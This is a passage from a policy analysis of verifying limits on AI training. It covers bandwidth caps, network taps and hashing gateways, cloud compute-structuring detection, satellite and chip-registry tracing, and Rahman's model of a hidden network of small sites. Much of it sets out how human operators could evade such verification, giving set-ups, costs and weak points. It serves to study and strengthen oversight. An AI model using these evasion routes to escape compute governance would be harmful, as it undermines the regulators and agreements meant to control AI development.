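The traffic formula for low-communication training gives a rough idea of what would happen with other models. Suppose that a training step takes 10 seconds and replicas exchange updates every 500 steps, so that a round lasts 5,000 seconds. At two bytes per weight, an update is 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights and 1,342 gigabytes for one with 671 billion, the size of DeepSeek-R1. Dividing by 5,000 seconds gives the average traffic that each replica sends:

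| Settings | 8 billion weights | 671 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 1.6 GB/s | 134 GB/s |
| Exchange every 500 steps, uncompressed | 3.2 MB/s | 268 MB/s |
| Exchange every 500 steps, compressed 150-fold | 21 kB/s | 1.8 MB/s |
| Exchange every 30 steps, compressed as in Covenant-72B | 0.73 MB/s | 61 MB/s |

These are calculations, and nobody has trained either model this way. The lowest figures combine heavy compression with infrequent exchanges, which researchers have mostly tested separately. Covenant-72B compressed its updates about as heavily but exchanged them every 30 steps. Its compression factor also assumes updates start at four bytes per weight, so compressing a two-byte update 150-fold would be about twice as severe. Pushing both methods this far might produce a worse model.

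With 150-fold compression, training the smaller model needs only twice as much traffic as text generation did in the prototype, and about a fiftieth of the proposed limit. If the operator also spread the exchanges evenly, neither of the prototype's alarms would go off. The larger model would still slightly exceed the limit.

The margin also depends on the limit, and proposed limits differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Joshua Clymer's essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a cap of 100 kilobytes a second for a rack with the computing capacity of about 100 H100s. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design for capping traffic in data centres, recommends 125 megabytes a second for a rack of 72 newer GPUs.

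The proposed bandwidth limits differ because they assume different permitted workloads. Clymer starts from Google's average use, assuming about 3 million H100-equivalents and 480 trillion tokens a month, which is roughly 6,000 tokens, or 20 kilobytes, a second for each rack. Lucid Computing allows for a rack running at full capacity on image-heavy requests, which could take in 30 to 60 megabytes a second, and then at least doubles that figure.

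The format in which tokens are sent also affects how low a bandwidth cap can be. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, notes that chatbot services often send each token in its own labelled message of about 250 bytes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's rough comparison of training and inference assumed two bytes per token. A verifier could require operators to use compact messages, which would allow a lower cap, but operators would have to change the software that serves customers.

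If a run needs more traffic than the cap allows, it slows down by roughly the ratio of the traffic needed to the cap, even if the chips keep training while data is in transit. Sending uncompressed updates for the larger model would take about 270 times the time available under a cap of 1 megabyte a second, but only about twice the time available under Lucid Computing's cap. A test with one small model and one cap can't establish the margin for other combinations of model and cap.

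### Putting a cap around each group of chips

These calculations assume that a whole replica fits inside the capped group. If it doesn't, the cap also restricts the much heavier traffic within the replica, and exchanging updates less often won't reduce that traffic.

Lucid Computing's design uses bandwidth limits and aims to prevent anyone from pre-training a model larger than those already permitted. It would divide a data centre into "pods", each just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. A device at the edge of each pod would cap that pod's traffic, and a router would send incoming requests to pods at random. Pods would have no direct connections to each other.

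Training takes more memory than inference because the chips have to store gradients and the optimiser's running averages as well as weights. Lucid Computing estimates that a current frontier model has 6 trillion weights, which would fit in a pod with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. Training a model ten times larger would take the memory of 36 to 71 such pods. DiLoCo normally requires a full replica in each well-connected group, so it would lose its main advantage for a model of that size.

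The operator would instead have to put different layers of the model in different pods. Intermediate results would then pass between pods for every token, forwards and backwards. Lucid Computing estimates the slowdown as at least:

slowdown = T × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × β)

Here T is the number of tokens a pod could process per second without the cap, S is the number of stages the layers are divided into, b is the data sent per token at each crossing, β is the cap, and f is the fraction of pods where a given message would be useful. Under one set of assumptions that favour the operator, T is 12,000, S is 16, b is about 8 kilobytes after compression, β is 125 megabytes per second and f is 1/16. Training then slows by a factor of about 370. Lucid Computing's general estimate for a model of this size is a factor of at least 350, and it thinks 1,000 or more is more likely.

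Most of the slowdown of 370 comes from random routing. If every message reached a pod that could use it, f would be 1 and the slowdown would be about 24. Lucid Computing acknowledges that the slowdown could fall to about 25 if the operator chose which pods each router served, so it wants auditors to shuffle them regularly. Raising the cap tenfold would also make every slowdown ten times smaller.

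The figures come from an analysis that an AI system produced for Lucid Computing, and no one has built the design yet. The company plans to build a version and have others try to defeat it. Until then, the estimate justifies testing the design but not relying on it.

The design offers much less protection against the training of smaller models. At 16 bytes per weight, training a 671-billion-weight model takes about 10.7 terabytes of memory, which would fit in one pod with some room for intermediate results. Each pod could then hold a replica of the model, and random routing would be little obstacle because every replica needs the same combined update.

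Lucid Computing says the cap and router would still prevent such a run from spreading efficiently over many pods, but this is doubtful for low-communication training. With the heavy compression in the example above, each replica would send about a seventieth of what the cap allows. Downloads would be a tighter constraint, because about 70 replicas would use up the cap if each fetched all the others' updates separately, as in Covenant-72B. A central synchroniser could reduce the downloads by merging the updates first. All of this depends on whether such heavy compression works for a model of that size, which would have to be tested.

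Some hardware also makes small pods impractical. Cankaya points out that Google connects more than 9,000 of its chips in a single pod. A bandwidth cap around a pod that large might not interfere with a frontier training run.

### Network taps and fingerprints

On optical fibre, a tap can be a simple splitter that diverts part of the light to a second cable. Copper is much harder to tap, because a device has to decode the signal and send it on again. Cankaya expects that developing such a device would require help from chip or network suppliers and take at least a year before manufacturing could start. Fibre taps alone would miss the traffic inside many of the newest racks, which runs over copper.

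The verifier doesn't have to receive the operator's data. A tap can calculate a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly differ if even one bit changed. The operator keeps the original data and the verifier keeps the hash. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there rerun the declared work and check that the result matches.

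Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose doing this on every cable that carries information between a data centre and the outside world. Traffic leaving the data centre would pass through a gateway that works as follows:

1. The gateway replaces parts of each message that the operator could otherwise fill in freely, such as certain connection numbers, and evens out the timing. Either could carry a hidden signal.
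2. It hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier.
3. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that no secrets are leaking.

The replacement numbers must be random, and neither side can be allowed to choose them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. As a result, the system doesn't need a chip that both governments trust. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

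A gateway at the edge of the data centre is meant to stop the results of forbidden work from getting out, but it doesn't directly prevent the work itself. Guards and inspectors would have to make sure there was no other way out. Cankaya and colleagues leave open the problem of messages hidden in users' prompts.

Cankaya estimates that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs serving chatbots would exchange about 600 gigabits a second with the outside world. Equipment to handle 100 times that traffic would cost $885,000, only about 0.01 per cent of the price of a large AI data centre. Taps on the optical links between racks and larger groups of chips would cost 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of that price and could only sample the traffic, but they could capture gradients directly, which would be strong evidence of training.

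Cankaya's preliminary estimate is that an operator could still slip about 100 bits a second past the edge taps. At that rate, one update of the 8-billion-weight model, even compressed 150-fold, would take more than three months to send. If the estimate is right, this route is too slow for sharing updates between sites. Cankaya considers the rate the most important unknown about edge taps and wants researchers to test it on real data-centre traffic.

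### When updates leave the site

Multi-site training sends updates across the boundary that these taps are meant to monitor. If the agreement permits the run and the operator has declared it, the verifier can compare hashes of what one site sent and what the other received. A match shows that the data arrived unchanged. It would also establish that the two jobs belong to the same run, which is the evidence needed for claim B (that the declared sites are not jointly carrying out a forbidden run). It would not rule out a copy going to a third site along the way.

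The amount of data sent in ordinary training is a serious obstacle to using network taps. WEKA's two-site cluster has a link of 136 terabits a second, more than double the capacity in Cankaya's cost estimate. The operator would also have to store all the traffic the taps hashed. A site that sent the full gradient of a 671-billion-weight model every 10 seconds would add 11.6 petabytes a day to that storage.

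Low-communication training makes these records far smaller. Exchanging updates every 500 steps would reduce the total to about 23 terabytes a day, and also compressing the updates 150-fold would reduce it to 155 gigabytes. But the records would be harder to check, because the verifier would have to rerun all 500 inner steps of one replica to reproduce a single update, unless the operator had saved the replica's state along the way.

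Undeclared updates are harder to detect, because a meter at the site boundary measures everyone's traffic together. If one replica of the 671-billion-weight model were hidden in a data centre with Cankaya's 600 gigabits (75 gigabytes) a second of traffic, its updates would add an average of 0.4 per cent to that total if uncompressed and about 0.002 per cent if compressed. The same updates could be obvious at the edge of a single rack. Data centres also exchange large files for ordinary reasons, such as copying a finished model or making backups, so the verifier would need to check the contents of the traffic as well as its volume.

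Bandwidth caps inside each site would help under an inference-only agreement. A replica filling a whole site would need thousands of chips to exchange gradients at every step, which the caps would make extremely slow. An operator would have to use replicas small enough to fit inside a single capped group of chips.

If an agreement permitted some training, however, the operator would need the internal caps lifted for approved jobs. The verifier would then have to determine from the traffic between sites whether those jobs were sharing updates. The two-server prototype provides little evidence about whether a verifier could do this, because it measured traffic between individual servers and did not include a site boundary that other traffic also crossed.

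### Would the limits slow training enough?

Clymer argues that current prototypes would probably do little to slow AI development, mainly because of reinforcement learning. A developer could use the monitored servers only for inference, to generate attempts at problems, and calculate the updates at a small undeclared site.

The operator would still have to send new versions of the model in and some of the attempts out. At 100 kilobytes a second, even a 3-gigabyte part of a model would take about eight hours to upload. Developers normally update the model every few minutes during reinforcement learning, but Clymer thinks a delay of a few hours would probably be acceptable.

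A verifier who reruns a sample of the outputs should notice text that the declared model didn't produce. But current prototypes tolerate a mismatch of about 1 per cent, because the same model can give slightly different results each time it runs. Clymer suggests that an operator could stay within this tolerance and still learn enough from the best 1 per cent of attempts.

That last claim is the weakest part of the argument. Clymer also cites an experiment in which performance began to fall when training used only a sixteenth of the attempts, or about 6 per cent. At 1 per cent the loss would presumably be larger and might be severe. The essay is based on about a week's research. The way round the limits that it describes is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it.

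Clymer thinks that any one of three stronger measures would make training impractical with today's algorithms:

- The verifier could account for more than 95 per cent of each server's computation or memory as declared work.
- Servers could have their memory wiped every few minutes, before a new version of the model had time to arrive.
- Rerunning outputs could become precise enough to leave less than 0.01 per cent of the traffic for hidden data.

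Kimpson and colleagues' best limit from power readings left 5.9 per cent of a chip's capacity unexplained. This is close to the first target, but it depends on favourable assumptions. Memory wipes may be impractical because the verifier would have to erase more than 99.99 per cent of a rack's memory, including parts that are hard to inspect.

More precise reruns look promising. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that modern inference software gives exactly the same results on a rerun if the verifier knows certain details of how the operator ran it. The verifier would then not need to tolerate a 1 per cent mismatch in the calculations. In a related design, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, the operator shows that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output. A better prediction leaves less room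 for hidden data in the output.

When Clymer first wrote the essay, Clymer knew of no prototype that had met any of the three targets. A later note in the essay, however, says that accounting for memory and rerunning outputs are probably workable at short notice.

Clymer and Lucid Computing appear to disagree about bandwidth caps mostly because they discuss different kinds of training. The 350-fold slowdown in Lucid Computing's analysis applies to pre-training a model ten times larger than today's, and the analysis leaves out reinforcement learning within a pod. Clymer is mainly concerned with improving existing models. Caps could therefore delay the next large increase in model size while having little effect on reinforcement learning. That might be enough for an agreement about model size, but not for one meant to pause all capability progress.

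Better algorithms could weaken the limits further. Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways around the stronger measures, but much less if AI were already speeding up research. Developers might also make progress by training thousands of small models, each on a single rack, and sharing only the experimental results.

The argument about reinforcement learning also depends on how much computing power an operator could hide. Clymer assumes about 5 per cent of the total. According to the essay, intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden military equipment had a median error of up to 15 per cent, and AI chips should be easier to count than missiles.

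## Training divided among small or undeclared sites

Power probes, meters and network taps produce evidence only about the sites where a verifier has installed them. An operator who wanted to exceed a limit on training could divide the run among monitored sites, each with a job that looks permitted. The verifier would then have readings from every chip involved but would have to work out that the jobs belonged together. The operator could instead use sites the verifier doesn't know about. The verifier would then have no readings and would first have to find the chips.

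Detectors tested at declared sites can therefore provide evidence about claim B (that the declared sites are not jointly carrying out a forbidden run) but not about claim C (that no forbidden run is happening anywhere).

### Splitting a run across cloud providers

Compute structuring, or splitting a training run to avoid oversight, resembles the financial practice of breaking a large payment into amounts too small for banks to report. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that regulators could detect it. They build on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that cloud firms keep records of their customers' computing, verify it and sometimes enforce rules.

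A customer can split a training run among providers in sequence or in parallel. In a sequential split, one provider trains the model for a while, and the customer then moves the partly trained weights to the next provider. This needs no special training method, and Seferis and Fist consider it the most straightforward kind of evasion. In a parallel split, jobs at several providers run at the same time and exchange updates. Low-communication training helps with parallel splits.

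The argument that regulators could detect both rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud firms can host frontier training.
- Each firm records the hardware, running time, network traffic and energy use of every job.
- Each firm checks who its customers are.
- The firms share records of large jobs with each other or with a regulator.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, since a model that takes much longer will be out of date.

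Detection then works as follows:

1. Each provider compares every job with three thresholds, for total operations, operations per second, and bandwidth between servers. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and a job that exceeds any of them counts as potential training.
2. For each customer, the regulator collects these jobs from all the providers and adds up the operations of jobs that follow one another.
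3. It also adds up jobs that run at the same time, if they exchange more than a set amount of data.
4. If a total exceeds the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three to four years, inspectors investigate.

The first step is deliberately crude. A customer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training needs, so disguising a large job doesn't bring it below the thresholds. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest listing every job above 10²⁴. A thousand H100s at full rated speed reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, so the list would include many ordinary inference services. Seferis and Fist accept this because they expect so few companies to be involved that unnecessary inspections would be affordable.

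Rahman and Tajdari object that the whole defence fails if customers can disguise training from the firms that host it. This overstates the problem for the first step, which relies on totals, but the objection is reasonable when someone has to decide which of the listed jobs are training. A new disguise can fool a classifier until researchers retrain it, so inspectors might have to examine the customer's code instead.

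Low-communication training causes more trouble for the third step. Seferis and Fist would set the limit on data exchange by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the number of updates in ordinary training, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude. They considered methods that cut communication about 500-fold, and argued that even a thousandfold cut would leave plenty of traffic to detect. Covenant-72B's replicas sent roughly 1/4,400 of the data that ordinary training would have required, so their uploads would have fallen below a limit set at a thousandth of ordinary traffic.

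Seferis and Fist also argue that a training job shouldn't normally exchange data with the outside world, so any exchange is suspicious. That argument was more convincing before large companies began routinely training across several sites. They also expect updates to move at regular, recognisable intervals, but Kryś and colleagues report that INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and they think operators could probably mask such a pattern. Seferis and Fist acknowledge one case in which their method fails, a frontier run whose parts exchange almost nothing. They add that a hundred small parts would be harder to catch than ten large ones, and that regulators might then need checks built into the hardware.

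The assumptions about institutions are also doubtful. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), American cloud providers have no binding duty to verify their customers or to share that information with the government. Providers probably know who their largest customers are, but a regulator can't use that informal knowledge to add up one customer's jobs at three firms. The method also searches one customer's jobs at a time, so it depends on identity checks to reveal that apparently separate customers are the same organisation.

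All of this assumes that the hosting provider is honest. That assumption is reasonable for an American developer renting from commercial clouds under domestic law. Between rival states, however, the same government might control both the developer and the provider, so the other side would have little reason to trust the provider's records. That side would need its own instruments, as well as evidence of what passes between sites.

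### How small a facility can be before it disappears

A government can use satellites to look for undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s.

Cooling equipment can reveal a data centre. A 10-megawatt facility can fit into 2,000 square metres but needs large chillers or an array of cooling towers, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with a tenth of that facility's computing capacity can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

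The 10-megawatt figure comes from open research by Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to recognise data centres. It found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also assume at first that nobody is trying to hide data centres. If operators actively conceal sites, they can't rule out undiscovered facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

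According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how its researchers find and measure data centres, Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. An automatic search for cooling equipment might therefore miss a site well above 10 megawatts. Epoch AI's analysts did find Amazon's buildings in Mississippi by comparing their shape with a known site in Indiana, but this method works only if the owner keeps using a familiar design.

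Electricity records would be of limited help in finding such sites. A power company can see a 10-megawatt load that hardly varies between day and night, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites.

A site just below the satellite limit, with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed, could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten months. An operator who managed to hide one such building would not need distributed training. Dividing the run among much smaller sites becomes attractive only if inspectors, registration rules or informants would expose a building of that size.

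### Chips traced to owners and to places

Governments could also start by tracing the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies that the data groups together, and the rest belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

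Knowing who owns chips doesn't reveal which building they are in. Koopmanschap and Barten say that 15 per cent of chips have been traced to particular facilities, but that figure is out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites in November 2025. By September 2026 Epoch AI had traced 44 per cent to 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers* page. Its estimate for 3 December 2026 is 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

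The other half isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and says that many facilities under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. The rapid improvement suggests that a determined government could find much more. Still, the researchers were looking for companies that publish press releases and apply for building permits, so their success is little evidence that an owner who does neither could be found.

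The ownership figures are also estimates, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* derives from company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. It records who owns the chips, not who uses them, and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips.

### Rahman's model of a hidden network

Rahman, who works at MIRI, asked what an evader could train using only sites too small to require registration. Rahman assumes the strictest rule yet proposed, from the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, which covers any site with more than 16 H100-equivalents. A site at that threshold has about a six-hundredth of the capacity that satellites can reliably detect. The sites communicate over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits a second, and a run may last up to 740 days. Newer hardware and methods would normally overtake a model that took two years to train, but Rahman reasons that a treaty would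 slow that progress.

A simulator estimates how much of the network's work is useful. It multiplies the operations the chips perform by an efficiency factor η, which has up to four parts:

η = η(interval) × η(compression) × η(replicas) × η(activations)

- **Interval** is the loss from exchanging updates rarely. It grows with the logarithm of H, the number of inner steps. For a model of 250 billion weights and H = 50, the factor is about 0.91.
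- **Compression** is the loss from sending approximate updates. Rahman sets it at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, based on Covenant-72B.
- **Replicas** is the loss from averaging copies of the model that have learned from different data. At 0.15 to 0.90, it does the most damage in most of the simulated runs.
- **Activations** applies only when a model is too big for one site. Several sites then hold different layers and send each other compressed intermediate results.

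The product is the amount of computing that a single data centre would need for the same training. Rahman then applies a second factor, χ, for the balance between the number of weights and the amount of training data. Any training budget has a best balance between the two. Small sites don't have the memory for a large model, so the evader trains a smaller one on more data than is best for the budget. A data centre could match that model's quality with less computing.

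The table shows the cheapest set-ups that Rahman found. The 10²⁴ limit comes from the proposed treaty, 10²⁵ from the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ from a California law. The GH200 is an Nvidia chip with more memory than the H100, and the A100 is an older chip.

| Compute to exceed (FLOP) | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | η × χ | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 78% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
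| 10²⁵ | 34 | 544 GH200s | $31 million | 23% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 31,250 A100s | $441 million | 5% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion | 8% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Rahman estimates that distributing a 10²⁵ FLOP training run would make the hardware about three times as expensive as for training in one place. Slower connections would raise the hardware cost from $31 million at 100 megabits a second to $119 million at 30 and $2.8 billion at 10. But each site would need less than 40 megabits a second, below the average American household's upload speed, and no government is likely to throttle everyone's broadband to catch a few evaders. The bandwidth caps proposed for declared data centres would not affect these sites.

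### How much weight the estimate can bear

Rahman concludes that distributed training can exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using hardware that no proposed rule would monitor, and that it can produce models as capable as current frontier models. The results support the claim about thresholds much better than the claim about capability.

After both adjustments, the $3.8 billion network produces a model equivalent to one trained in a data centre with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That equals Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, and is about a twenty-fourth of its estimate for Grok 4. Rahman argues that the adjustment for shape is too harsh, because developers often train small models for longer to make them cheaper to use. That is a fair point about modest overtraining, but this model would train on 51 times the ideal amount of data.

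The network's chips would have to perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to achieve the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a rule that counts operations, the evader would therefore break the law well before having a model of the kind the limit was meant to cover.

The estimates are extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 replicas, then extended them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas. Covenant-72B provided a check on a larger model and led Rahman to raise the simulator's assumed compression from 16-fold to 150-fold. But that run merged at most 20 updates at a time, so it couldn't test the penalty that matters most, the one for hundreds of replicas. Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10²⁶ FLOP. The quality-adjusted figure for 2,000 sites falls by 49 per cent with cautious values for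 compressing intermediate results over eight groups of layers.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Rahman thinks the extrapolations are typically pessimistic, and new methods may do better. But the model assumes that the evader has tens of trillions of tokens of good, unrepeated text and that every site finishes its work on time.

Time is a bigger weakness. Rahman says that even six-month runs would exceed the thresholds by wide margins, but this can't be true of the two cheapest set-ups without more hardware. At 40 per cent of rated speed, the 32 H100s would need about 19 months to pass 10²⁴ FLOP. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the simulated network of 75,000 chips may need up to two years, presumably because the chips spend most of that time waiting for intermediate results to cross slow connections. The same chips in an ordinary data centre could finish in about three weeks. An organisation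 that could secretly buy 75,000 H100s would therefore have a strong incentive to put them in a few larger buildings and accept the greater risk of discovery.

The threat is therefore most credible for the smallest training run in the table. Passing 10²⁴ FLOP takes two replicas, a setup researchers have tested many times, and an LLM only slightly larger than Covenant-72B. The 10²⁵ case needs about twice as many replicas as the experiments on which the model is based. The 10²⁶ case needs thousands of sites to train together, which nobody has tried at anything close to that scale.

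### Registries, memory limits and informants

Detection signatures can't help until someone has found a site, so Rahman recommends four other measures. The ratings below are Rahman's judgements of how well each measure would work, not results of trials.

| Measure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
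| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |

**A chip registry** would record who holds each chip and every transfer or disposal. Its clear advantage over detection signatures is that it would reveal missing chips whether their owner synchronises them at every step or every 500 steps. Distribution makes the registry more useful, since an inefficient network needs more chips. New chips are comparatively easy to track because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three make the high-speed memory that AI chips use.

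Chips already in use are harder to track and restrict than future ones. Future chips could prove their location by answering coded messages from servers at known locations, since the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Some could require a licence that expires unless the authorities renew it. Most existing chips lack the necessary features, and their owners can't add them. Low-communication methods can also combine different kinds of chips, so an evader could use old, unregistered hardware for part of a run.

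**The memory threshold** covers sites that the treaty's original definition missed because it measured only computing speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty A100s count as just under 16 H100-equivalents but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s, so a site with A100s can hold a larger model. MIRI has amended the definition to cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s.

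Rahman estimates that this change would cut the largest model an unregistered site could hold from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. An evader would need five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. MIRI said in its April 2026 announcement that the change nearly doubles the cost, but in a paper a month later Rahman put the increase at roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

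The amendment doesn't affect the cheapest way of breaking the treaty's own limit. Rahman's set-up for 10²⁴ FLOP has two sites with 16 H100s each, which puts each site exactly at the threshold for both speed and memory. The 10²⁶ set-up uses the same kind of site. The memory threshold matters for runs between these two sizes, where the best hardware has extra memory. Even there, Rahman presents it mainly as a way to make an operation larger and easier to expose by other means.

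**Whistleblowers** become more likely as the number of sites grows, because more people have to buy, install and repair the equipment. MIRI argues that a hidden network would need tens of thousands of sites and that its organisers could never be sure that everyone would stay silent. Rahman's results imply far fewer sites: 34 for 10²⁵ FLOP, or perhaps 170 with the memory limit. A few trusted people could run the two sites needed for 10²⁴ FLOP. Rewards could still encourage people to report, and Rahman suggests copying the US financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty. Rewards would do less to expose a state programme, since one country's law can't easily protect informants in another.

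For **challenge inspections**, which take place at short notice, inspectors need a lead on where to look, because random visits would almost never find a site with 16 H100s. Rahman cites the precedent of US and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities, at 18 a year. But Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and a site with 16 H100s would fall below that threshold.

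Once inspectors reached a suspicious site, they could again use the methods developed for declared sites. Rahman warns that a regulator who finds one site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger run. Probes on the site's power cables could at least show whether its chips were training, and its records might lead inspectors to the other sites. Inspectors would have to visit several sites at once, because some low-communication methods let a run continue when a site drops out.

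The treaty is also meant to slow the development of these methods. *Article VIII* of the published draft, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, lists distributed and decentralised training among the kinds of research that an international body would control or ban. These restrictions might prevent further improvements, but DiLoCo and its main successors are already public.

### What a chip-accounting pilot would have to show

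Anyone running a trial of chip accounting would need to report how many chips could go missing unnoticed. The table compares Rahman's set-ups with the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. The last column gives the number of random checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing, assuming an operator declares a million chips but has secretly moved some to a hidden network.

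| Compute to exceed (FLOP) | Chips needed | Share of world stock | Random checks per million declared chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 32 | 0.0002% | About 89,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 544 | 0.003% | About 5,500 |
| 10²⁶ | 75,296 | 0.4% | About 40 |

The inspectors' task looks easy at the highest limit, but at the lowest they would have to check nearly a tenth of the declared chips. That might be possible if software did most of the checking, but it would be very slow by hand. A pilot that could reliably detect a shortfall of a thousand chips would be useful for an agreement with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP but nearly useless for one with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

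Checks on declared chips can't reveal chips that an operator never declared. The pilot would therefore have to start from the manufacturers' shipping records, not the operator's list, and follow each chip to its final location. Epoch AI notes that manufacturers often deliver to companies that assemble servers, and that installation can take weeks or months more. At any moment, many chips are legitimately between owners. Inspectors would also have to count the chips at different sites at the same time, or find some other way to stop an operator from presenting the same chips twice.

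Broken hardware would also cause innocent gaps. While training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, Meta had about one hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of GPU time. At that rate, a million chips would have about 175,000 failures a year. Most failures don't require scrapping a chip, but if one in a hundred did, owners would scrap 1,750 chips a year, more than three times as many as the 10²⁵ network needs. The pilot would have to measure the real rate and test a way of proving that scrapped chips no longer work.

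It would also need someone to try to deceive the accountants. An independent team could withhold some chips from the declaration or alter some records, without telling them how many, and then publish the smallest shortfall the accountants detected. The European trial of two servers already checks where its 16 chips are, but it can't show how many chips go missing from a large and changing stock.

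A pilot's result would depend on who takes part. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so a pilot with one or two of them could cover millions of chips. These companies have professional inventories and few reasons to lose track of chips. Small cloud firms, universities, resellers and buyers in countries outside the agreement would be a harder test, and they could supply all the chips for a network of 544.

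## When a test result carries over to untested conditions

A pilot tests certain chips, programs, sites and opponents, but a verifier will later face others. A finding has external validity if it also holds for places, groups or conditions that the study didn't cover. For example, a detector that catches training on one server may not catch a run spread over two regions. Studying the original result more carefully can't settle whether it will, because that depends on how the two cases differ and whether the difference affects the signal it relies on.

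Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers mostly discuss "threats", the things that could stop a result from carrying over, rather than "licensing assumptions", the conditions under which it would carry over. They suspect this is because listing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption clearly attracts criticism. A readiness claim needs to put its licensing assumptions in writing, because critics would have to test them.

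### From Los Angeles to New York

In Pearl and Bareinboim's simplest example, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the researchers only need to adjust for the different mix of ages:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every age z

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome, and do(x) means that the researchers decide who gets the treatment. The star marks New York. In words, they multiply the result for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population, and add up the products.

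The same calculation applies to a detector. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham's simulations, the fixed-frequency power test caught 98 per cent of steady training runs and 23 per cent of those with moderate drift. If a pilot had equal numbers of both, the test would catch about 60 per cent of its runs. If nine in ten real runs drifted, the same test would catch about 30 per cent of real runs. A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use without the mix of runs used to measure it.

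Adjusting for the wrong variable can make a prediction worse. Suppose the researchers recorded people's language skills instead of their ages, and skills differed between the cities. If New Yorkers learn languages younger, the difference doesn't change how the treatment works, and the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. If New Yorkers have better skills because they are older, the researchers have to adjust. The recorded data could look the same in both cases, so the researchers need to know what caused the difference.

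Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark every mechanism that might differ between the population studied and the one the result is applied to. Leaving a mechanism unmarked is an explicit assumption that it is the same in both, and if every mechanism is marked, nothing carries over. For low-communication training, the diagram would mark how often replicas exchange updates but not the need for forward and backward passes at every inner step. Network traffic depends on the marked mechanism, while a chip's current depends mostly on the unmarked one, although the diagram should also mark how the software divides the weight update among chips.

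### Three conditions for a detector

For verification, the licensing assumptions come down to three conditions:

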